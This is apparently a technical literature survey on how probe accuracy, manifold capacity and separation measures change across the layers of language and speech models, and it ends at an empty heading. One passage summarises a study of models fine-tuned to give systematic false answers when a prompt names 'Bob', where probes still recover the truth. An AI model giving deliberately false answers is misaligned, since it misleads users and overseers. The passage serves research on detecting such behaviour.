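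Zacharopoulos and colleagues report a steeper decline in probe accuracy. Greek case endings mark who does what to whom, so a clause's verb can come before or after its subject without changing the meaning. The researchers built 128 sentences with a relative clause in one order or the other, using the same words in both, and ran them through a 32-layer Greek version of Llama 3.1. Probes could tell the two orders apart from early layers on, did best in the middle layers, and fell almost to chance in the final ones. Results were broadly similar with a set of 1,024 sentences and with two related models.

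However, Zacharopoulos and colleagues trained the probes on only four numbers for each sentence at each layer: the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis of the activations. A fall to chance means that these four numbers no longer differ between the two orders. A linear probe trained on the thousands of individual activations might still have separated them. The high scores in the middle layers are equally hard to interpret, because variance, skewness and kurtosis are nonlinear functions of the activations.

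They then trained a probe on layers 20 to 31 and applied it to earlier ones. It labelled 99.3% of the verb-first clauses and 98.0% of the standard-order clauses as having the standard order. Zacharopoulos and colleagues take the first figure as a sign that late layers recode the sentence towards the standard order instead of just losing the information. But the probe could give nearly every clause the same label because typical activation values shift between early and late layers, leaving every sentence on one side of the threshold.

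Two other results are better evidence for a change of direction. The AUC, which does not depend on the threshold, fell below 0.5, and the probes' weights changed sign around layer 22. But the late probe was trained on layers where word order was becoming hard to detect, so its weights may not mean much.

### Scores that fall from an early layer on

Properties of the word itself are the most likely to decline early, since the embedding already identifies the word. In the survey by Tikhomirova and Wulff, word frequency was most accessible in early layers, while pleasantness, concreteness and social meaning peaked later. This order was somewhat similar across all ten models, with rank correlations above 0.30 for every pair and above 0.70 for some pairs with the same architecture. Part-of-speech information also declines in RoBERTa, a decline that Hewitt and colleagues traced to the fading of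 the original embedding.

### The layer where a concept forms

A property can also be assigned to the layer where its representation changes most, instead of the layer where a curve peaks. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* At each layer, they took the difference between the average vectors of positive and negative examples, scaled it to length one and projected the positive examples onto it. They defined the "belief point" as the layer with the largest single-step rise in the average projection, and also required probe accuracy there to be within a few points of its maximum.

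| Concept | Gemma-2-2B: layer (accuracy) | Llama-3.2-1B: layer (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 14 (88.2%) | 1 (55.2%) |
| Reasoning | 15 (87.6%) | 9 (76.5%) |
| Sentiment | 21 (80.1%) | 15 (63.0%) |
| Toxicity | 22 (90.0%) | 14 (90.9%) |

A linear probe can detect toxicity from the early layers of both models, so the Gemma column does not show the layer at which toxicity becomes linearly separable. Two features in Gemma's first layer, one responding to insults about mental capacity and the other to expletives and slurs, already explain much of the toxicity score. Palit and colleagues chose their definition because the residual stream carries information forward, so a late layer can score well without having computed anything.

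The definition could also place belief points too late in the model, because projections grow when vectors get longer, as they tend to do with depth, even if the two classes are no easier to separate. This may partly explain the late values for toxicity and sentiment. In Llama-3.2-1B, the belief point for truthfulness has little meaning, because a probe with 55.2% accuracy hardly detects the concept.

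For the reasoning label, Palit and colleagues contrasted questions from HotpotQA, which require several facts, with trivia questions that require one. One feature that appeared only for the HotpotQA questions responds to choices such as "formal or casual", so the probe may have partly learned how those questions are phrased.

### Theory at the last layer, results in the middle

The theorems of Park, Jiang and their colleagues place linear structure at the last layer. Lee and colleagues ask why experiments instead find the clearest separation, the lowest probing error and the most effective interventions in the middle layers. They add that reports of nonlinear structure come most often from the last layer. Kantamneni and Tegmark, for example, found that several models represent the numbers in two-digit addition on a spiral. Skean and colleagues proposed reasons why middle layers give better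 all-purpose representations, but Lee and colleagues do not think these reasons explain why the representations should be more linear.

The mismatch is partly explained by differences in the properties tested. The experiments that accompanied the theorems tested only the last layer, using gender, translation, plurals and country–capital pairs, each of which changes which word comes next. The experiments that found a peak in the middle layers tested properties such as sentiment, political perspective and sycophancy, usually at positions where they matter much less for the next word. The theorems don't cover these cases, so a middle peak does not contradict them.

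The spiral is also consistent with them. For the model to answer a sum correctly, the unembedding must give the right number token the highest score. This does not require the numbers' values to increase along a single direction.

What remains to be explained is why scores fall at all after the middle.

### Specialisation for the next token

If late layers specialise in predicting the next token, probe scores should stay high through the final layer for properties that determine that token and drop for other properties.

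The nine datasets of Jin and colleagues allow a rough test, assuming that their probes read the last token of each prompt. In four of the datasets (IMDb, STSA, HateEval and Sarcasm), the prompt ends by asking for the label, such as whether a review is positive or negative, so the label should determine the next token if the model knows it. Of these four, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct did best on IMDb, STSA and HateEval, which are exactly the three datasets whose probes scored highest at the last layer of LLaMA-2 7B. On Sarcasm, which LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct labeled correctly only 66% of the time, the probe lost 2.7 points after its peak.

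Coinflip prompts also end with a request for the answer, but LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct was at chance, and probe scores on LLaMA-2 fell by 10 points. This fits too, because the output layer requires a linear encoding of the answer the model will give, which may be wrong. Counterfact and StrategyQA prompts do not end with a request for the label, and scores fell by 6 and 7 points.

Some results do not fit this account well. Cities does not end with such a request, yet its score barely fell, and the score for STSA in Gemma-7B dropped slightly in the final layers. The evidence is also limited to nine datasets, and the figures for direct answers come from a different model. But the results of Ju and colleagues agree with the account, since the property they probed determined the answer and its scores mostly kept rising. The psycholinguistic survey agrees with it too, because the late decline was clearer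 in decoders, where a word's vector has to predict the next word, than in encoders, where it does not.

The evidence gives less support to a stronger version of the explanation, that late layers erase any information not needed to predict the next token. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight models of up to 12 billion parameters on 12 datasets to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. In one dataset, for example, the models learned to accept a sum whose first digit is one too high when the prompt contained Bob. For prompts with Bob, the next token therefore depends on the false answer.

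They trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. Probes from the middle layers usually still tracked the truth, while probes from later layers transferred less predictably. Despite this apparent decline, truth was still linearly accessible at the last layer, where a probe fitted to the correct answers had an AUC of 0.862 for Bob's prompts and 0.867 for Alice's.

The late layers therefore still encoded the truth. In Alice's prompts the truth and the model's output coincide, so a probe trained on them can learn either one. Late layers represent the output strongly, and a probe that has learned the output fails on Bob's prompts. When a study tests its probes on a new kind of data, accuracy may therefore peak in the middle layers even if linear accessibility stays level through the last layer. However, Mallen and colleagues mostly fine-tuned with small changes to the weights,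 which may have left the original encoding of truth in place.

### The choice of token

The choice of token can shift the whole curve of probe accuracy across layers, as with the athlete's sport. Ju and colleagues found that tokens closely tied to the fact held information from the passage in lower layers than other tokens did. For the question "What is Mike Flanagan's occupation?", a probe on *Mike* or *occupation* succeeded in early layers, while a probe on *What* or the apostrophe succeeded only in later ones. Ju and colleagues attribute the delay to attention, which has to spread the information between positions. In higher layers, the other tokens held as much of the information as the entity tokens, and even more.

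The position of the probed token is also relevant to the decline. Armstrong and colleagues probe the last token of a candidate answer, when the answer has already been given. The text that follows probably depends little on whether the answer was right, so the next-token account predicts a decline in late layers.

In the viewpoint experiment, Yang and colleagues attribute the fall after layer 20 to a change of task within the network. They identified a few attention heads in layers 21 to 28 that strongly affect the answer. One gathers the candidate objects, and two others select one. But these heads act at the end of the prompt, whereas the probes were applied at the newline after each turn. The next word there is always "Observation", whichever way the viewer is facing, so orientation doesn't help predict it. This seems a more direct reason for the fall.

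Even this reason is incomplete, because the direction and angle of the turn are just as useless for predicting "Observation", yet probes still recovered them almost perfectly in most layers. Their encoding may have been much clearer initially, so that it could weaken considerably before accuracy fell. Or later layers may happen to overwrite the activation directions that encode orientation but not those that encode the turn.

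### Properties that take longer to compute

Properties also become available at different depths because some take more computation than others. The direction of a turn is readable almost immediately, but the resulting orientation is readable only after many layers. A quarter of the way through LLaMA-2 7B, the probe for Cities had reached 93% accuracy and the one for Coinflip 61.5%. Coinflip questions ask whether a coin is still heads up after several people have each flipped it or left it alone, so the answer depends on whether the number of flips is odd or even, which is the exclusive-or problem with more inputs. Jin and colleagues also found that larger models in a family generally reach their plateau at an earlier relative depth, as one would expect if a given property takes a certain amount of computation and larger models do more of it per layer.

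This explains where a curve begins to rise but not why it falls, since a property computed by one layer could stay in the residual stream.

Some facts never become linear by the test used in a study by Merullo and colleagues, which Lee and colleagues describe. The study looked for a linear map from a subject's vector in a middle layer to the vector of the matching object at the end of the network. It found one for pairs that often occur together in the training data, such as a country and its capital, but not for rarer pairs, such as a company and its chief executive. The curve for the same relation can therefore differ depending on how well known the examples are.

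### A change from linear to nonlinear form

Falling linear scores could also mean that late layers keep a property but store it in a form that no weighted sum can recover. Linear encoding would then decrease with depth, the reverse of the usual claim. Tikhomirova and Wulff leave this possibility open because they used only linear probes, and Zacharopoulos and colleagues also leave it open.

Yang and colleagues repeated their orientation probes with MLPs in place of linear classifiers. Accuracy was higher overall, but in Qwen2.5-VL-7B it still rose over layers 1 to 20 and fell over layers 21 to 28. If the late layers had only changed how orientation was encoded, an MLP with enough training data should have stayed as accurate. In this model, orientation became harder to recover in the late layers with either kind of probe.

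## Geometric measurements of how separable classes are at each layer

A linear probe tests one set of boundaries between classes, and its score depends partly on how the researcher trained it. Researchers can avoid some of that dependence by treating each class's representations as a cloud of points and measuring the clouds directly, for example their sizes and the distances between their centres. These measurements can show whether classes become easier to separate linearly with depth. They can't settle whether early layers encode a property nonlinearly, because low separability can also mean that a layer doesn't encode the property at all.

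### Manifold capacity

Computational neuroscientists call such a cloud a manifold. Suppose a layer contains $P$ clouds, one for each class. Label each whole cloud + or − at random, keep only $N$ random dimensions of the representation, and check whether a flat boundary separates the + clouds from the − clouds. With many dimensions almost every labelling works, and with few hardly any does. If half of the labellings work at $N_c$ dimensions, the *manifold capacity* is

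$$\alpha = \frac{P}{N_c},$$

the number of classes that flat boundaries can separate per feature dimension. For example, 80 classes that need 400 dimensions have a capacity of 0.2.

If every class is a single point, the capacity is 2. If each class consists of 50 points scattered without any structure, it is 2/50, or 0.04. Between these extremes, capacity depends on the clouds' radius $R$, relative to the distance of their centres from the origin, and on the effective number of dimensions $D$ over which they spread. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky derived an approximation for high-dimensional clouds in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (2017):

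$$\frac{1}{\alpha} \approx \frac{\big\langle \max(0,\; R\sqrt{D} - t)^2 \big\rangle_t}{1 + R^2},$$

where the angle brackets stand for an average over a standard normal variable $t$. With $R = 1$ and $D = 25$, the capacity is about 0.08. Halving the radius raises it to 0.17, and halving the dimension instead raises it to 0.15. Correlation between the clouds' centres, which this formula leaves out, lowers capacity.

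High capacity is harder to achieve than a good probe score because it requires the classes to be separable using only a small random selection of dimensions. A probe can use any direction in the representation, including one along which the classes barely differ.

### Capacity at each layer of five language models

*Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (Cohen, Chung and colleagues, 2020) applied this theory to image classifiers. *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (Mamou, Le and colleagues, 2020) extended it to transformers, measuring BERT, its variants RoBERTa, ALBERT and DistilBERT, and the original GPT. DistilBERT has six layers and the others have twelve.

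They grouped words by five kinds of label, including tree depth, the number of grammatical links between a word and the root of its sentence. They sampled 50 instances per class and averaged the results over five samples, but the deepest tree levels had as few as four instances.

Mamou and colleagues extracted vectors from BERT-type models, which learn by filling in hidden words, under two conditions. In the masked condition, they replaced a word with the mask token and assigned the vector at that position to the hidden word's class. In the visible condition, they left the word in place. The table shows how capacity changed with depth in BERT.

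| Label | Classes | Masked position | Visible word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word identity | 80 | Rises | Falls steeply |
| Part of speech | 33 | Rises | Falls |
| Semantic tag | 61 | Rises | Falls slightly |
| Named entity | 18 types, each with separate tags for first and later words | Rises | Changes little |
| Tree depth | 22 | Falls | Changes little |

At masked positions, capacity rose by similar relative amounts for words, parts of speech, semantic tags and entities. Each class's cloud of points became smaller and lower-dimensional, and the clouds' centres became less correlated. At visible words, capacity fell by about 0.6 for word identity and about 0.06 for semantic tags. The other models showed similar trends.

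Two controls support the finding that capacity rises with depth at masked positions. When Mamou and colleagues gave BERT random weights, capacity at these positions fell with depth, so the rise must come from training. When they shuffled the labels, capacity stayed close to the lower bound for unstructured points at every layer.

The fall for tree depth is harder to interpret, because depths are numbers and capacity treats them as unrelated categories. If a layer arranged depths 1, 2 and 3 in order along a line, a linear regression could predict them perfectly. But no single cut along that line separates depth 2 from depths 1 and 3, and many random labellings would be inseparable for the same reason. Capacity can therefore be low for a quantity that a network encodes linearly. Mamou and colleagues suggest that a measure based on regression might suit tree depth better.

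### Information that is supplied and information that is predicted

The contrast between masked and visible words suggests that information becomes more separable when the model has to predict it and less separable when the input supplies it. At a masked position, the input contains nothing about the missing word except its place in the sentence. The model has to identify the word from the context and represent it in a form that the linear output layer can read. Parts of speech and entity types probably become more separable along with the words because they help narrow down which word is missing.

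The embedding of a visible word already identifies it. Before the first layer, the 50 instances of *company* differ only in their positions, so they form a very compact cloud. Each layer then adds information from the surrounding sentence, which differs for every instance, so the cloud spreads out. Across 25 models, Li and Subramani's linear probes also recovered word identity less accurately in deeper layers.

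The rise in class separability at masked positions supports the claim that linear encoding increases with depth. It provides little evidence about whether early layers encode properties nonlinearly, because information about the missing word may not have reached the masked position in those layers.

A visible word's part of speech depends partly on the word itself and partly on its context. To isolate the effect of context, Mamou and colleagues chose 25 words, such as *back*, *cut* and *close*, that each occur as at least three parts of speech. For these words, capacity for part of speech rose with depth to a peak in the middle layers, whereas for randomly sampled words it fell. Classes with few members, such as determiners, started out well separated and became more tangled, while classes with many members, such as nouns, changed little. Averaging over all words therefore hides an increase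 in separability for words whose part of speech depends on context.

Mamou and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT to label the parts of speech of visible words. Capacity for part of speech at these words then rose with depth instead of falling. Over the first 50 training updates, this capacity increased from 0.09 to 0.24, while the model's F1 score on the task rose from 0.04 to 0.87. Capacity at masked positions, which did not occur in this training, hardly changed.

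Prompting can produce a similar effect without any change to the weights. In *The Geometry of Prompting*, Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) used sentences labelled independently for sentiment, topic and intent. They prompted decoder-only models to classify the sentences by one label and measured capacity for all three at the last token, where the model gives its answer. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised capacity for the requested label from about layer 12 to the last layer. It also raised capacity for the other two labels in earlier layers, but lowered it in the final ones. Since the sentences were the same in each case, the difference must come from the task in the prompt.

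### Where capacity and accuracy disagree

Capacity measures how well the best linear classifier could separate the classes in a representation, which may be better than the model itself does. When Kirsanov and colleagues varied which five worked examples appeared in the prompt, the model's accuracy ranged from below 0.1 to about 0.6, but capacity at the last layer barely changed. They conclude that when accuracy was low, the classes were still well separated, but along directions that the unembedding did not use well.

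Capacity can also fall while probe accuracy rises. Mamou and colleagues trained linear classifiers (support vector machines) to detect parts of speech at visible words in BERT. When they trained on 80% of the data, accuracy rose with depth, as an earlier probing study had found. When they trained on only 10%, accuracy fell with depth, as capacity did. The representations and the type of classifier were the same in both cases, so whether part of speech "becomes more linear" in this experiment depends on how many examples the probe gets. Voita and Titov designed code length to capture this kind of dependence.

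Mamou and colleagues explain the disagreement by two opposing changes in later layers. Across all words, the clouds for different parts of speech overlap more, which lowers capacity. But when the same word can be used as different parts of speech, the representations of those uses move apart, and a probe with enough training data can use that separation.

In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chun, Polo and Chung, 2026), capacity and linear probe accuracy diverge as the model writes its answer. The open language model Ministral 3 8B Reasoning worked through nested true-or-false expressions one operation at a time. At each step, the researchers grouped 256 expressions by the result of a given operation and measured how separable the "true" and "false" groups were. In layer 20, capacity peaked just before the model wrote the result, then quickly fell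 almost to a random baseline. It rose again, less strongly, when a later operation needed the result. Linear probes, however, were still more than 90% accurate while the model worked on the next two operations.

The rise in capacity began in layers 13 to 15. By the token just before the result, capacity had risen in all layers, with the sharpest peak in the deep ones. Afterwards, it stayed elevated in the early layers but fell in the middle and deep layers. So capacity for a single property could be highest in deep layers at one token and in early layers a few tokens later.

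Chun and colleagues take high probe accuracy to mean that the model has retained a value, and high capacity to mean that the value is ready for use. This distinction is useful, but capacity alone doesn't show whether a value is ready. The linear map at the start of an attention head can pick out a direction along which the representations vary only slightly, so later layers might still be able to use a value after its capacity has dropped.

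### The law of data separation

Capacity gives a separate number for each layer. He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, looked for a rule that connects the layers. They started from an established measure of class separation that compares the spread within classes to the spread between their means. Let $SS_w$ be the covariance of the representations around their own class means, and $SS_b$ the covariance of the class means around the overall mean. The *separation fuzziness* is

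$$D = \mathrm{Tr}\left(SS_w\, SS_b^{+}\right),$$

where $SS_b^{+}$ is a generalised inverse, needed because $SS_b$ usually has no ordinary one. For two equally common classes, this simplifies to $4\sigma^2/d^2$, where $d$ is the distance between the class means and $\sigma^2$ is the variance within classes along the line joining them. A smaller value means better separation. Unlike the effective penalty of a ridge probe, it does not change when all the vectors in a layer get longer by the same factor.

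In trained image classifiers, He and Su found that each layer reduces fuzziness by roughly the same factor $\rho$:

$$D_l \approx \rho^{\,l} D_0, \qquad 0 < \rho < 1.$$

For a 20-layer fully connected network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, $\rho$ was 0.818, so fuzziness halved about every 3.45 layers. In nine networks with different depths and training methods, the correlation between $\log D_l$ and the layer number was −0.997 or stronger. The law also appeared in several convolutional networks. It appeared in small residual networks when He and Su counted each block as one step, but was less clear in deeper ones.

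This is a more precise form of the steady improvement that Alain and Bengio saw with probes. It also fits the idea that layers make a nonlinear encoding more linear, since later layers of such a network cannot add information about the class. He and Su note that linear transformations leave fuzziness roughly unchanged, so its decline depends on the network's nonlinear steps.

However, the evidence comes mostly from training images. Each of the main experiments used about 1,000 training images, and He and Su chose the learning rate that produced the clearest law. One of their networks followed the law closely on CIFAR-10 and classified all its training images correctly, but classified only 23.85% of new images correctly. Much of that network's orderly separation must therefore be memorisation. On new Fashion-MNIST images, the law held only loosely.

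The law also depends on batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations using statistics from a batch of examples. Without it, the pattern was unclear even in networks that had trained well. He and Su did not find the law in BERT after fine-tuning it to classify the sentiment of sentences, whether they used the vector of the first token or the average of all token vectors. They suggest that BERT's layers may learn features of individual tokens, which a measure for whole sentences would miss.

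### The law of next-token prediction

In *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2024), He and Su therefore changed both the measure and the property. They fitted a linear regression at each layer to predict the next token's number in the model's vocabulary. Their measure, the *prediction residual* (PR), is $1 - R^2$, the share of variance that the regression leaves unexplained. The residual again shrank by a roughly constant factor per layer, $\mathrm{PR}_l \approx \rho^{\,l-1}\,\mathrm{PR}_1$. The pattern appeared in GPT-1, GPT-2 and several Llama, Mistral and phi models, and also in RWKV and Mamba, which are not transformers. It was absent at initialisation and became clear after about 8,000 training steps in Pythia-1B, a small open model.

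In GPT-1, the factor was about 0.993, so the residual fell by only around 7% between the first layer and the twelfth. A regression on token numbers is also an odd test of next-token prediction, since it treats token 5,000 as lying halfway between tokens 4,000 and 6,000. The algorithm that builds the vocabulary does give the order some structure. When He and Su shuffled the vocabulary, the residual still declined with depth but followed the law less clearly. They also tested eight text collections and, for each model, used the one that gave the strongest correlation. With an unsuitable collection, only the general decline remained.

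He and Su also measured the ordinary separation fuzziness in four language models, using the next token as the class. It tended to fall with depth but did not follow a clear law. They note that a vocabulary has more tokens than the representation has dimensions, and that different tokens can follow nearly identical contexts. The claim that linear encoding increases with depth requires only the downward trend, which was more consistent across these checks than the constant factor.

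Even an exact law for next-token prediction would not mean that every property develops evenly. The residual is an average over many tokens and contexts, so a network could reduce it by a similar amount at each layer while computing a particular fact, such as an athlete's sport, in only a few layers.

The same regression also supports the contrast between information the model is given and information it predicts. He and Su used each token's vector in GPT-2 XL, Llama 3 8B Instruct, RWKV-Raven and Mamba to predict the previous token, the token itself and the next two tokens. With depth, predictions of the previous and current tokens got worse, and predictions of the next two got better. Mamou and colleagues had to compare masked with visible positions to see this contrast, but He and Su found both trends in the same token's vector.

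### Why intermediate layers can give better representations

Next-token prediction improves up to the last layer, but that layer is often not the best for other uses. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) compared the layers of several language models on 32 tasks from a standard benchmark for text embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole texts. An intermediate layer did better than the last one on nearly every task. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

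Only ten of the tasks were ordinary classification. The others involved comparing, grouping or ranking texts, which depends on the distances between vectors. A layer can do well on these tasks because the differences that matter to people correspond to large distances in that layer. The last layer can do worse even if a trained linear probe could recover the same properties from it.

To explain the results, Skean and colleagues calculated seven measures that need no class labels. Three measure how widely representations spread: the entropy of the tokens within a prompt, the entropy across prompts, and the effective rank, a related estimate of the number of dimensions in use. Curvature is the average angle by which the path from one token's vector to the next turns. The other three, InfoNCE, LiDAR and DiME, measure whether a text's representation stays recognisable after small changes such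 as typing errors.

Entropy is central to their account. If the rows of $Z$ are the token vectors of a prompt and $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $ZZ^\top$, its usual form is

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}.$$

It is zero when all the vectors lie along one line and $\log k$ when they spread equally over $k$ directions.

In Pythia-410M, entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers. The drop grew during training and was greater in larger Pythia models. Skean and colleagues conclude that the middle layers discard noise but keep the information that many tasks need, whereas the last layer can become too specialised to the training objective. Results from image transformers give some support to the idea that the objective matters. In AIM, which predicts an image piece by piece, entropy dropped and accuracy peaked in the middle layers, while in four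 models that don't predict images this way, accuracy rose up to the last layer.

The entropy drop cannot be the whole explanation, because BERT's intermediate layers also outperform its last one even though its entropy stayed high throughout. In Pythia-410M, all the measures correlated strongly with task performance across layers, with DiME, curvature and InfoNCE among the strongest. But these correlations are computed over only a few dozen layers, and two quantities that both change smoothly with depth can correlate without one causing the other.

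Low entropy doesn't show which information a layer has lost, either. In the formula above, a single token with a much longer vector than the rest can make one eigenvalue dominate, which lowers entropy even if the other tokens remain as distinct as before. The middle layers can also look compressed by entropy but expanded by another measure of spread. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the estimated dimension of the representations peaks about 40% to 60% of the way through the network, for example at layer 20 of 48 in GPT-2 XL, and falls to between 11 and 15 in the final layers. Neither measure tests whether a particular property is linearly accessible at a given layer.

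## Linear and nonlinear probes compared at the same layer

If early layers typically encode properties nonlinearly and later layers re-encode them linearly, nonlinear probes should outperform linear probes by a wide margin in early layers, and the margin should shrink with depth.

### Inflection and word identity in 25 models

Li and Subramani trained both kinds of probe on 25 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. They probed for a word's inflection and its lemma (the dictionary form). The sentences came from Universal Dependencies, a collection of texts with grammatical annotations for every word. They tested 20 of the models on English. For Chinese, French, German, Russian and Turkish, they used the multilingual models Qwen2.5 and mT5, and Goldfish, a family of small models each trained on a single language.

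The ridge probe used the same penalty at every layer, and the MLP probe had 64 hidden units. Selectivity was measured by giving each word a fixed random label, as Hewitt and Liang did.

The linear and MLP probes were almost equally accurate on inflection at every depth. Even in Turkish, the hardest language, linear accuracy stayed between 0.85 and 0.92. Li and Subramani's tables contain 95 comparisons of the two probes on English inflection, from 19 models at five depths each. The MLP was within three points of the linear probe in 91 of them, and the linear probe did better in the other four. The random forest, also a nonlinear probe, reached only 0.65 to 0.90, so nonlinear probes aren't automatically stronger.

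Linear accuracy for inflection does rise a little, from an average of 92% at the start of the network to 97% a quarter of the way through, across the 20 English models. If the information behind that gain had been encoded nonlinearly at the start, the MLP should have scored about five points higher than the linear probe there, but it generally did not. In Llama-3-8B, for example, the MLP went from 92.0% to 97.2% and the linear probe from 91.2% to 97.1%. The first vector for a form such as *walk*, which can be an infinitive or a present tense, does not yet contain the context needed to tell which it is.

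### Does word identity become nonlinear with depth?

Among the English models, linear accuracy on the lemma fell most in DeBERTa-v3-Large, a relative of BERT, from 0.91 to 0.31. Among the languages, it fell most in Turkish, from 0.95 to 0.25. In Russian, it ended at 0.6 to 0.8. Li and Subramani conclude that the encoding also becomes increasingly nonlinear, but whether it does depends on the gap in accuracy between the linear and nonlinear probes.

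The next table averages their results for the 20 English models, with the gaps in percentage points.

| Depth | Linear accuracy on the lemma (%) | Gap in accuracy | Gap in selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 89 | 0 | −3 |
| 25% | 84 | +5 | −6 |
| 50% | 73 | +9 | −5 |
| 75% | 72 | +6 | −4 |
| End | 66 | −8 | −4 |

The accuracy gap between the MLP and the linear probe fits their conclusion for the first half of the network. The gap was wider in the middle than at the start in 18 of the 20 models, all except the two versions of Pythia-6.9B. It narrowed after the middle, and at the last layer the MLP did worse than the linear probe in 13 models. In GPT-2 Small, the MLP recovered 7.5% of lemmas at that layer and the linear probe recovered 53.0%.

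A result like that reflects the MLP rather than the representation. This MLP has to compress each vector into 64 numbers before choosing among thousands of lemmas, whereas the linear probe has a separate set of weights for every lemma. Training may also have failed in some cases. The last row of the table therefore can't show how linear the encoding is.

The gap in selectivity is negative at every depth and shows no clear trend, which does not fit Li and Subramani's conclusion. They acknowledge this in an appendix, where they write that by this criterion a linear probe can reach most of the recoverable signal. They attribute much of the MLP's extra accuracy to memorisation.

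However, selectivity is a poor measure for this property. The control labels belong to words, so a probe has to recognise the word to get either the lemma or the random label right. Subtracting control accuracy from lemma accuracy therefore removes most of what the experiment is supposed to measure. This is clearest in Chinese, where words hardly inflect. Each lemma has essentially one form, so the control task is the lemma task with the labels shuffled. The linear probe's selectivity was about zero at every depth as a result, even though its accuracy ranged from 67% to 98%.

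In the middle layer of BERT-Base, the MLP beat the linear probe by 14 points on lemmas and by 21 on random labels. The test set contains other occurrences of the same words, so the gain on random labels means that the MLP was better at recognising words seen in training. The middle layers may encode word identity partly in a nonlinear form that the control task hides. The gap may also arise because the probes use different loss functions. Ridge regression minimises squared error against thousands of targets that are almost all zero, while the MLP minimises cross-entropy, which usually suits classification better. A linear probe trained with cross-entropy could distinguish between these explanations, but the comparison doesn't include one.

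Languages in which each lemma has many forms make a better test, because a probe for the lemma must link different forms of a word, which doesn't help it fit random labels. In Turkish, the MLP was more selective than the linear probe in several model families. In the Russian Goldfish model, the MLP's selectivity went from 7 points below the linear probe's a quarter of the way through the model to 3 points above it at the end, but in the Qwen2.5 models it stayed below for Russian. These results modestly support Li and Subramani's conclusion, but only in some of the models.

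Neither measure shows a positive gap at the start that later closes. However, word identity is easy for a linear probe to recover from the first layers, because the embedding gives every token its own vector. A network that encodes word identity linearly at the start could still encode other properties nonlinearly.

Training seems to make word identity harder to recover. In OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B, linear probes predicted the lemma more accurately at early training checkpoints than at later ones, while accuracy on inflection stayed high throughout. Selectivity generally increased during training.

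### Outlier activations

Some of these models have a few activations that are far larger than the rest. The largest reach about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the GPT-2 models also have large ones. In Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, the largest activations grow gradually to 30 or 40 in the final layers. In the middle layers of the models with these outliers, one or two directions account for 50% to 90% of the variance, while in other models it takes hundreds of directions to reach that share.

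Probes can still recover information from these layers, even though a few directions dominate them. In the middle layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a linear probe recovered inflection with 96% accuracy. Such a probe can give the outlier direction almost no weight and use directions that vary far less.

Outliers could still distort the comparison of probes. An MLP trained by gradient descent may learn badly when a few of its inputs are much larger than the others. The ridge probe avoids that problem because it has an exact solution, but the effect of its fixed penalty depends on the scale of the inputs. Qwen2.5-1.5B also had the widest accuracy gap for word identity, 29 points in the middle layer, so the outliers are a plausible cause. But they don't explain the pattern across models. BERT-Base had a gap of 14 points without such concentrated variance, and Pythia-6.9B, which Li and Subramani group with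 GPT-2 and Qwen for the unusual shape of its middle layers, had a gap of −4.

### Linear scores that rise without a gap

The steepest rise in Li and Subramani's results is for Russian. In Qwen2.5-7B, the linear probe recovered 31.5% of Russian lemmas at the start of the model and 96.0% a quarter of the way through, while the MLP went from 31.2% to 96.0%. For French and German, the linear probe's accuracy in this model similarly rose from about 50% to 94%, and the MLP's was slightly lower.

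This is probably because the tokenizer splits many words in these languages into pieces. Li and Subramani probed the vector of the last piece, which initially contains no information about the earlier ones. Attention then brings information from the earlier pieces to that position. Over these layers, the results support the claim that linear encoding increases with depth about as strongly as they could. They contradict the claim that early layers encode properties nonlinearly, because an MLP recovers no more from the first layer than a linear probe does.

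Speech models give a similar result. In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) probed four of them for speaking style, using recordings of the same sentences in seven styles, such as happy, whispered and laughing. One model was Whisper, which only transcribes speech. The other three feed the output of an audio encoder to a language model. In each test, the researchers trained the probes on three speakers and tested them on a fourth.

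In Whisper, the linear probe's accuracy rose from 50% at the first layer to 83% at layer 24, and was 82% at the last layer. An MLP probe with 256 hidden units scored 48%, 82% and 80% at the same layers. Across 19 layers of the four models, the MLP's score minus the linear probe's ranged from −4.1 to +0.4 points and averaged −1.0.

This case differs somewhat from the Russian words because Koduru and colleagues averaged each layer's vectors over the whole recording, so they did not miss the information simply by leaving out a position. The style must be present in the sound, and some function of the first layer's full output can recover it, but a modest MLP given the average could not. However, averaging discards the order of the sounds, and an MLP trained on only three voices may fit their peculiarities. The study also provides little evidence about early layers in general. It was designed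 to check places where representations change abruptly, such as the connection between the audio encoder and the language model, and the first layer of Whisper is the only early layer among the 19.

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct sentences that place one object relative to another, such as a book above a cup. They trained linear and nonlinear probes to predict which of six relations the sentence stated, and tested them on objects that had not appeared in training. The experiment used layers 8, 16 and 24 of 28 and did not include early layers. The linear probe scored 100% at all three layers, and the nonlinear probe scored 100%, 100% and 97%.

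Tehenan and colleagues chose these three layers because linear probes already did well there, so nonlinear probes had little room to do better. The task is also easy because each sentence contains the word or phrase for the relation. A probe only needs to detect that attention has copied it to the end of the sentence.

They also report that the spatial directions become better organised with depth. After they projected the directions onto a few principal components, "above" and "below" were 43 degrees from being exact opposites at layer 8 and 12 degrees at layer 24. In the full space, the figures were 58 and 63 degrees, so the improvement depends on the projection.

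### A wide gap that partly closes

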